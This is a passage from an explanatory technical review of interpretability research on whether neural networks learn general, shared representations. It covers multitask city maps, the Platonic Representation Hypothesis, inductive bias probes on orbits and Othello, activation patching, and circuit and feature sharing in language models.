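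Models trained on two tasks had much more similar representations than models trained on one. Their similarity, measured by CKA, was above 0.84 for all the combinations Park compared, including those with no task in common. Adding a third task increased similarity only slightly in most layers. The model could not learn the crossing task on its own, but learned it when trained on any other task at the same time. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main principal components of the activations resembled a map of the world.

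Each line named a single task, so these models could have learned separate solutions, as the cued network did. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two experiments used different architectures and tasks. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks, but the number of distinct training lines also changed. Every model processed 42 million lines, but the two-task models had two million distinct lines and the single-task models had one million.

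### Adding new cities to the map

A model with one shared map should be able to learn a new city's position from one task and use it in all the others. Park tested this with 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis. Park fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 lines of one task that involved Atlantis, mixed with a smaller sample of ordinary lines, and measured in two ways how well the model had integrated the new cities.

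One was performance on questions about Atlantis in each task. For tasks with numerical answers, the score was

improvement = log(E_before / E_after) / log(E_before / E_ordinary)

where E_before and E_after are the errors on Atlantis questions before and after fine-tuning, and E_ordinary is the original model's error on ordinary cities. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the model handles Atlantis as well as it had handled other cities. If the error falls from 1,000 to 100 and the ordinary error is 10, the score is 0.5. For the other tasks, Park used accuracy in the same way but without logarithms.

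The other measure was a linear probe for coordinates, fitted on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied unchanged to the Atlantis cities. The probe can succeed only if the model encodes the positions of the Atlantis cities along the same directions as those of the ordinary cities.

Fine-tuning on angles improved the model's answers about Atlantis in all the tasks, whereas fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Park next fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well on any task as the better of its two tasks would alone. Pairs that included distance fell short, so adding the distance data had made the model worse at using the new cities in other tasks. The probe's errors on Atlantis were also nearly ten times as large for these pairs as for the others.

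When Park included the invented cities in the original training, the probe located them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis was not the problem. A model with about four times as many parameters also did worse when the pair included distance.

Park calls distance a divergent task because models trained on it alone had an unusually low CKA with models trained on other tasks. Across pairs of tasks, the CKA between single-task models partly predicted how well the seven-task model could learn new cities through one task and use them in the other. But distance is the only divergent task in the study, and Park describes the evidence as correlational, so it is hard to say what makes a task divergent or how common such tasks are.

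Probing the seven-task model on the original cities would not have revealed this weakness. The model had an accurate map of those cities, but further training did not always add new cities to the map. This is another reason to repeat a test of generality after further training.

### Whether models converge as tasks multiply

Park's results are relevant to a broader proposal by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One of their explanations is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

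Adding tasks can't increase the number of solutions, almost by definition, because a representation that is good enough for ten tasks is good enough for any five. But the number may still be enormous. If a network is large enough, a separate table of answers for each task remains a solution however many tasks there are. Huh and colleagues also argue that larger models converge because they are more likely to be able to express the best representation. But a larger model also has more room for a separate representation for each task, so increasing size could make representations either more general or more task-specific.

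Their evidence comes from 78 image models that had already been trained. They grouped the models by performance on a suite of new tasks and measured how much the models in each group agreed about which photographs were most similar to each other. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models when compared on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The models differ in size, data and training method, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the number of training tasks, as Park's experiment tried to do.

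Some of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. Two layers with 1,000 independent random activations each, compared on 1,000 inputs, have a CKA similarity score of about 0.5. With 100 activations each, the score is about 0.09. Measures based on nearest neighbours are much less affected. For ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, the expected overlap between unrelated layers is about 1%.

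Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, especially for deeper models, because they have more pairs to choose from. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs so they no longer match the other's, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers. They count a score as similarity only if it is higher than shuffling usually produces. After this correction, most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between them were not similar. The correction matters less for Park's result, because Park compared networks of the same width and depth at the same layer.

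*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. It points out that the earlier local and global measures differed in more than scale, because the local ones measured which inputs are related while the global ones also depended on numerical geometry. When it separates these two differences, models agree on relations globally as well as locally, and convergence weakens at both scales as the measure requires closer agreement on distances. The two papers therefore agree that models converge more on which inputs are related than on exact geometry. That agreement between models would not ensure that a probe direction from one works in another.

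### Agreement on a shortcut

A perfect match between two models' representations does not show that either is general. Suppose two language models trained on similar web text encode how often people repeat a claim instead of whether it is true. Their representations would group statements in nearly the same way, and both would misclassify a popular myth as true. Training on more tasks would help only if some of those tasks required the models to distinguish popularity from truth.

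*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. An internal state that responds to both true statements and popular myths could represent either truth or the disjunction "true or popular". Measures of how activations vary together can't distinguish between the two, so the paper recommends a more active, task-based analysis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data but finds no motivation for the further claim that they converge on reality. It argues that representations cannot converge to the underlying reality because that reality is not itself a representation.

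Disagreement is weak evidence too, since probes could read the same map from nearly all of Park's dissimilar single-task models.

### Using a training record alongside tests

A record of the training tasks can support predictions about cases outside the test set. In the setting that Vafidis and colleagues studied, someone who knows the tasks can check whether the tasks' directions span the space and work out which other questions should be answerable from the representation. A successful decoder test on a few regions is then stronger evidence about the other regions, because the reason it succeeded applies to them too.

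The record can also show which variables always occurred together in training, so testers can construct cases in which those variables differ. It helps them judge whether a supposedly new domain was already part of training.

For a language model, however, nobody has a complete list of the underlying variables, so we can't check whether the training tasks cover them in the way the theorem requires. We also can't reliably infer what a model lacks from a record of its training tasks, because networks often encode properties that none of their tasks needed, as Ravichander and colleagues found with verb tense.

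Sharing is even harder to establish from a record, because a network trained on a given list of tasks may have learned one solution or several. Vafidis and colleagues found the cued network's separate solutions only by examining its activations, and Park had to apply a probe to Atlantis to find that the new cities were missing from the map.

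## How a model adapts to new tasks that share the same structure

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a general test for the kind of failure that Park found when fine-tuning left Atlantis off a model's map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they give a trained model a little data on each of many new tasks that depend on the same underlying structure, and examine how it predicts the rest. They call the test an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means a model's tendency to learn some functions rather than others when the data allow several. The test uses only the model's outputs, unlike probes that train a classifier on activations.

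### The inductive bias probe

The researcher first postulates a set of states and a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In a board game, an input is a list of moves and its state is the resulting board. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board. The test then has four steps:

1. Create a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state, for example by flipping a coin to give each board the label 0 or 1.
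2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat this with many datasets, starting from the original model each time.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the fine-tuned copies.

The labels are random, so there is no correct answer for a state that the dataset left out. But a model that learns in terms of states should always give the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and it should often give different answers to inputs in different states. This leads to two scores:

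- R, for respecting state, is the share of cases in which two inputs with the same state get the same prediction.
- D, for distinguishing state, is the share of cases in which two inputs with different states get different predictions.

Suppose there are four inputs, with a₁ and a₂ in state A and b₁ and b₂ in state B. Two states can have four possible labellings, and each fine-tuning set uses one of them. A model that wrongly treats a₂ as belonging to state B would make these predictions:

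| Labels of A and B | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair a₁ and a₂ agrees in two of the four datasets, and the pair b₁ and b₂ agrees in all four, so R = 6/8 = 0.75. The four pairs that mix the states give 16 comparisons. Only a₁ differs from b₁ and b₂, and it differs from each in two datasets, so D = 4/16 = 0.25.

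Even a perfect learner has a D of 0.5 here, because the two states share a label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, the rescaled scores are 2R − 1 and 2D.

| Behaviour | R | D | R rescaled | D rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true states | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Treats a₂ as state B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
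| Gives every input the same answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A model can get a perfect score on either measure without having learned anything, so the two scores have to be read together.

When outputs are numbers rather than labels, two predictions rarely match exactly, so Vafa and colleagues compare the model with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state and fits the same small datasets. If the oracle's predictions for two inputs stay close across datasets, the model's should too.

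This test can use a random sample, unlike a test across "all domains", because a researcher who knows the states can draw tasks at random from a defined range of functions of those states. The results then apply to that range. But the researcher has to know the states in advance, and they aren't known for a concept like truth.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

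In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses, which together determine the next position. The team created 100 datasets of 100 examples. Each dataset used a different linear function of the state as its output, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

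The team also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the model received the true force at 1% of the recorded positions and had to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. The labels were sufficient for the task, since an oracle that copied the forces from the two most similar labelled states predicted them well.

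In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, the team described the model's force predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the five, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), didn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

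Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the model failed to learn Newton's law. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network on one test set, so the network computed the same function throughout. A formula search could return five unrelated answers simply because no short formula fits the predictions.

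### Lattices and Othello

The other two experiments use states that can be listed exactly. In the lattice task, something moves along a row of up to five positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that Vafa compares this to a frog on a row of lily pads. The input is the sequence of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the current position. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and the state is the whole board.

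Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in each setting. With five lattice positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. In Othello, it was legal at least 99% of the time. They ran the same test on untrained networks for comparison, fine-tuning them from random weights.

On the lattice, the scores were high with two positions and fell as the number grew. With five positions, training on moves raised the transformer's R from 0.268 to 0.483 but lowered its D from 0.742 to 0.677. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory, improved on both, from 0.456 to 0.782 and from 0.718 to 0.921. The Othello scores were as follows:

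| Network | R, untrained | R, trained | D, untrained | D, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on 20 million games did not measurably change how well the transformer respected the board, and made it more likely to treat different boards alike. In the other networks, R rose and D fell. The untrained RNN's D of 0.990 does not indicate skill, since its R is only 0.228 and random guessing would produce a similar pattern.

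Training on Othello did help with some new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello was 95.6% accurate, and the untrained one was 75.4% accurate. The trained networks did better on two similar questions about where black's discs were, too. So the networks had learned something about the board that was useful for more than predicting moves.

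The paper claims that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also did better on these three tasks. It combines the two scores into the ratio R/(1 − D) and reports correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but omits their signs. The published scores show that all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its D is so close to 1, and it was one of the least accurate networks. R alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8, which gives the claim some support, but only from one of the two scores and from ten networks.

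### Boards with the same legal moves

If these networks don't extrapolate from the board, they may extrapolate from something simpler, such as which next moves are legal. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and training a network only to predict legal moves puts less pressure on it to distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues tested this by splitting D into two parts. The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. The first score was higher in all five networks, and also on the lattice, where the three middle positions all allow the same moves.

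Networks fine-tuned to predict the whole board showed a similar pattern. The predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board.

These results suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves, but the gap could also have another cause. Boards with the same legal moves probably have more squares in common, and even a network that encodes the board perfectly may treat similar boards alike. Suppose a network encodes each of the 64 squares perfectly, and fine-tuning amounts to choosing a random linear readout. Two boards that agree on 60 squares would then get different labels in only arccos(60/64)/π, or about 11%, of datasets, instead of 50%, and the rescaled D would be 0.23. The boards in the test were similar to one another because they all came from openings of at most ten moves that led to the same position. Comparing pairs that share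 the same number of squares could separate the two explanations.

### Why a decodable board need not guide learning

Later Othello results seem to conflict with earlier ones because they label the board differently. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or the board. Probes with a hidden layer could recover the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Whether a disc is "mine" is the exclusive-or of its colour and whose turn it is, so a linear code for ownership doesn't provide one for colour, or vice versa. Hazineh, Zhang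 and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board linearly even from a single-layer network.

The network also uses this information. When Nanda and colleagues changed the encoded board during a run, the predicted legal moves changed to match. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), several studies have found that the network first updates its encoded board and then works out the legal moves from it.

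The disagreement could come partly from differences between the studies' networks, but a single network could produce both results. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, x and 3z. The first encodes the occupant of a square, with x = 1 for "mine" and x = −1 for "yours". The second encodes which of two groups of legal moves the board allows, with z = 1 or −1. The new task is to report x, and in the small fine-tuning set x and z happen to be equal.

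Every fine-tuning example then has activations (1, 3) or (−1, −3). If gradient descent trains a linear readout from zero weights, the weights stay proportional to (1, 3) no matter how long training lasts. The model gives a new input a score proportional to x + 9z, so whenever x and z disagree, its prediction matches z and is wrong.

A probe fitted on a large dataset in which x and z vary independently learns the weights (1, 0) and recovers x perfectly from the same activations. The probe's training data determine which of the two numbers matters. In the small fine-tuning set, x and z can't be told apart, so what the model learns depends on how strongly each is encoded relative to the other. A probe can therefore have perfect accuracy on a property that has little influence on what the model learns next.

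Training on legal moves could produce this kind of imbalance. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces how different parts of the training signal shape an Othello network. The part that directly rewards predicting the next move correctly favours squares that affect that move, and the paper finds that it produces the tendency to group boards by legal moves. Other squares can still be decoded above chance, but less accurately. The paper attributes this to two indirect effects: the network computes information it will use to predict later moves, and it uses the same weights at every point in the game.

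Park offers a related hypothesis for the trouble with Atlantis. The model may use one shared map to answer questions, while gradient descent on distance questions stores new cities in other parts of the activations, which Park calls hidden spaces. In Park's terms, modularity in the forward pass, when the model computes an answer, does not imply modularity in the backward pass, when training changes the weights. Park did not identify the mechanism.

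### Whether fine-tuning destroys the representation

An inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network it tests. If fine-tuning damages a good representation, researchers may wrongly attribute the resulting failure to the original training. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force, testing each on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

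| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning changed the later layers most, leaving their activations with a CKA similarity below 0.2 to the originals. Speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, but mass did not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses.

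Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. On a simulated supernova, the original networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes for the energy had correlations of about 0.2 at most. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. Since there was little to find in the original network, it must have learned most of what the probe detected during fine-tuning. An untrained baseline, like the one in the Othello experiment, can show how much a network could learn from fine-tuning alone.

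The reply also has weaknesses. It lists a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose after trying a range of values, and larger steps could do more damage. Internò and colleagues also chose their probe's layer using the same 50 test sets, which favours the probe. Their claim to have recovered Newton's law is only partly convincing, because the best formula from the probe adds a sine term to 0.1/r², and the inverse-square term contains neither of the two masses.

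A more basic problem is that the two groups tested different claims. Internò and colleagues fitted their probe on 10,000 trajectories, so its success shows that the force can be decoded. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network finds the force from a few examples. As in the toy example with x and z, a network can pass the first test and fail the second. Developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights need the second result, even if the network failed because fine-tuning damaged it. Those who train a new readout on frozen layers can rely more on the first.

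### Whether the postulated state is the right one

A network may also fail the test because it has learned a different but still general description of the same world. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on simpler orbits, all elliptical, and varied how many past positions the models could use. They then fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the orbit.

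| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as two world models. With a long history, a network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have. With only two positions, it has to compute the force. The networks with more history also predicted orbits better, so accurate prediction doesn't favour Newton's description. A network that uses ellipses could handle any planet around the same star, so its knowledge isn't specific to one orbit. But it would have no obvious way to predict the path of a rocket that fires its engine.

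They also found a problem with the original inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised, learned vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the published network, a linear readout of these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network would have trouble computing distances, and therefore forces.

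Much of the apparent disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Internò and colleagues about whether such networks represent the force comes from their different standards. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83 for a rescaled linear prediction. Internò and colleagues count this as recovering the physics, while Liu and colleagues treat even an R² of 0.9 as partial. Neither result shows that the networks would pass the inductive bias probe. Liu and colleagues didn't run the probe on their two-position network, so that would be a natural next experiment.

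Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that next-token prediction gives a transformer no inherent incentive to compress its history into a compact state. They add a second training objective, in which the network predicts its own next activations from the current ones and the next token. They report better planning and more compressed representations than with ordinary training.

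### Dependence on the procedure and the models

The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the researcher provides. When the number of examples per dataset rose from 10 to 500, the trained Othello transformer's R fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D rose from 0.363 to 0.853. The number of training steps mattered less for the transformer, but raising it from 10 to 500 lowered the RNN's R from 0.759 to 0.550. A statement about a network's inductive bias therefore has to specify the fine-tuning procedure.

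All the networks in the main experiments were small, and each learned one prediction task from one kind of data. Models trained on many tasks might do better. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, the models worked from examples in the prompt without fine-tuning, and the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces. They may therefore have had trouble recognising the task as well as applying what they knew about gravity.

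## Whether a model uses the same representation in different tasks

Researchers use interventions to test the remaining claim about generality, that the model itself uses one representation in several tasks.

### From one intervention to a test of generality

The basic method is called activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts:

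1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component, such as the residual stream at one layer.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

Copying a whole layer transfers everything it encodes. To test a single direction v of length 1, researchers copy only the strength along v. If h_A is the layer's activations for the Eiffel Tower and h_B those for the Colosseum, the patched activations are

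h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Suppose the layer has two numbers, with h_A = (3, 1), h_B = (1, −2) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The strengths along v are 2.6 and −1.0, so the patch adds 3.6v to h_B and gives (3.16, 0.88). The strength along v is now 2.6, the same as for the Eiffel Tower, and the part of h_B at right angles to v is unchanged.

The researcher can test generality by freezing v and applying the same patch in a second task. For example, the new prompt might ask which river flows through the Colosseum's city, and the model would normally answer "Tiber".

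| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Seine | The model uses v to encode the landmark's city in both tasks. |
| Paris | The direction v promotes the word "Paris" instead of encoding the city. |
| Tiber | In this task the model gets the city from somewhere else, or the patch missed the relevant layer or token. |

The second task should require a different answer from the first, or the first two rows would look the same. The third outcome is only weak evidence against sharing, because normally inactive components may take over when the patch changes one copy of the information, as Makelov and colleagues note.

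### Circuits shared by two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, examined whether GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI language model, uses the same components for two tasks. They compared the model's circuits, the sets of components that carry out each task. The components were attention heads, which run in parallel and each move information between tokens in their own way.

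In the first task, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Paul went to the market, and Paul gave a coin to" with the name that appears only once. In the second, the model reads a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and answers a question about the colour of one of them.

Merullo and colleagues patched one head at a time. They held the later heads at their original values, except for those whose response they wanted to measure. This method, called path patching, separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They began with the heads that directly changed the answer and worked backwards.

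Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word, such as the second "Paul" or the second "pencil", and end with mover heads, which copy a name or a colour from the prompt into the answer. The middle step differs. For names, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. For colours, a different group of heads collects information from the question and directs the mover heads to the right object.

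Together the two circuits contained 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both. Two sets of the same sizes chosen at random from the model's 384 heads would share only about two. Random selection is a weak baseline, since some heads may matter in almost any task, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. A better comparison comes from the smaller GPT-2, in which other researchers had found a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater. That circuit shared essentially no heads with the same model's circuit for names.

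Even when two tasks share a component, the component may encode different things in each. A mover head performs the same copying operation in both tasks, but it copies names in one and colours in the other. The difference is clearer in the inhibition heads, which were also active in the colour task but attended to all the colours on offer, including the correct one. A researcher who only checked which heads were active would have missed this. Replacing the inhibition heads' activations with those from another prompt slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer.

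GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced four attention heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Three were the inhibition heads, and the fourth was a head that makes whatever it attends to less likely as an answer. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. When they changed only the inhibition heads, it rose to 81.5%.

The researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the improvement in accuracy is not surprising. The more informative result is that the mover heads then paid less attention to those colours, as the circuit for names predicted. This suggests that the model could use the same inhibition mechanism for colours but does not normally do so.

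### Features shared across languages and contexts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the content carries over too. The study used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and approximated its MLPs with 30 million sparse features found without labels.

In one experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

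They then took features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym and substituted them, unchanged, for the antonym features in each language. The model gave a synonym of "small" in that language. When they replaced the size features with heat features, also taken unchanged from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

The synonym features had to be six times as strong as on the original prompt. The swap began to work at about four times their original strength in all three languages, which suggests that the features play a similar role in each. But they may capture only part of how the model encodes the operation, since they had to be made unnaturally strong.

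Another feature was active in tasks that differed more from each other. When the model adds 36 and 59, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" helps it produce the final 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of astronomical observations and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers, added to 1959, give the year of publication. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, even though the text contains no explicit sum.

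These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the examples as existence proofs. The examples show that some features are shared across contexts, but not how common such sharing is.

### One representation for many questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2026, examines whether some representations in Claude models play a role similar to the shared space in global workspace theory. This neuroscience theory holds that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a space that many brain processes can read. The paper gives a success rate over many tasks.

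The method finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. At a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the same token and all later tokens, then average the effect over 1,000 texts. The direction for "France" is the one that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to write "France" now or later.

Researchers tested whether different computations use the same direction to represent a country by swapping the strengths of two countries' directions. If a layer had a strength of 3 for France and 0.5 for China, the swap would make them 0.5 and 3 and change nothing else. They applied the same swap to prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time.

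A larger test used four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions about each and 12 swaps per question. The model's answer changed to the predicted one in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present along their directions. The model may represent small numbers in a way this method misses.

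The China direction might already contain "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", in which case the swap would insert the answers directly. In a separate test on two-step questions, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

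The same method also showed a limit to this sharing. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French while it read the question.

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | The text continues in Spanish |
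| Say whether the passage changes language | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

Results were similar across eight passages. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable from the activations in all four tasks, so a probe would not have distinguished the tasks. The model must use some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it does not use this direction to do so.

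A second experiment used the length of a line of text. Swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it had to state the length, and from "F" to "S" when it had to give the first letter of the number. But the swap did not change where the model put a line break, even though the model broke lines at roughly the right length.

These vocabulary directions also make up only a small part of the activations. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers fitted an ordinary probe direction for the unspoken intermediate concept and split it into two parts. The part made of vocabulary directions explained about 10% to 15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed it as predicted in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers held the vocabulary directions fixed. A probe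 can therefore consist mostly of information that has little influence on the model's answer.

The method favours tasks with verbal answers because it selects directions by their effect on words. It also misses concepts that no single token expresses. It could therefore fail to detect a representation that the model uses in many non-verbal computations.

### Predicting errors from the mechanism

If a model's answer depends on an intermediate step, checking that step on a new input might show whether the answer is right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks: the repeated names from the GPT-2 study, price ranges, facts about cities, multiple-choice exam questions, and an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter.

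For each task, they started with a simple algorithm that earlier research supported. To decide whether an item costs between $5 and $9, for example, a model can check the lower limit, check the upper limit, and answer yes if both checks succeed. They located the result of a check with distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions at right angles to one another. With these directions as the rows of a matrix Q, the intervention is

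h_patched = (I − QᵀQ) h_base + QᵀQ h_source

where I is the matrix that leaves h_base unchanged. This is the earlier formula extended to several directions. Training adjusts Q until the model's outputs match what the algorithm predicts after each patch. The share of patches with a matching output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Huang and colleagues then used the frozen directions on changed prompts, such as prices in lira instead of dollars. From each new prompt, they copied the located activations into runs on several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If nearly all those runs changed as the algorithm predicted, they judged the model's answer to the new prompt likely to be right. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

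They compared it with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Another of their methods, value probing, measures how clearly the located activations encode a particular value of the intermediate step. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, calculated from their published results.

| Method | Five original settings | Ten changed settings |
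|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens of the answer | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Correctness probe on the last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Correctness probe on the located activations | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. The exceptions were the exam questions with new option symbols and the Harry Potter task with longer prompts. The method had no clear advantage on the original exam questions, which range from law to algebra and have little in common except their format.

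The probe on the last token was almost as good as counterfactual simulation on the original prompts but much worse on the changed ones. This is good evidence that knowing what the model uses can help predict its behaviour under domain shift. But the tasks themselves stayed the same, and the researchers needed a plausible algorithm for each one. Some activations in early layers also had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

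### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network. It computes three activations, (x, 0, x), from an input x and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the network passes its input only through the third.

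Suppose the patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 uses the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which ignores the third activation. The formula changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, but only because a difference in the first activation has switched on the second, which is normally dormant.

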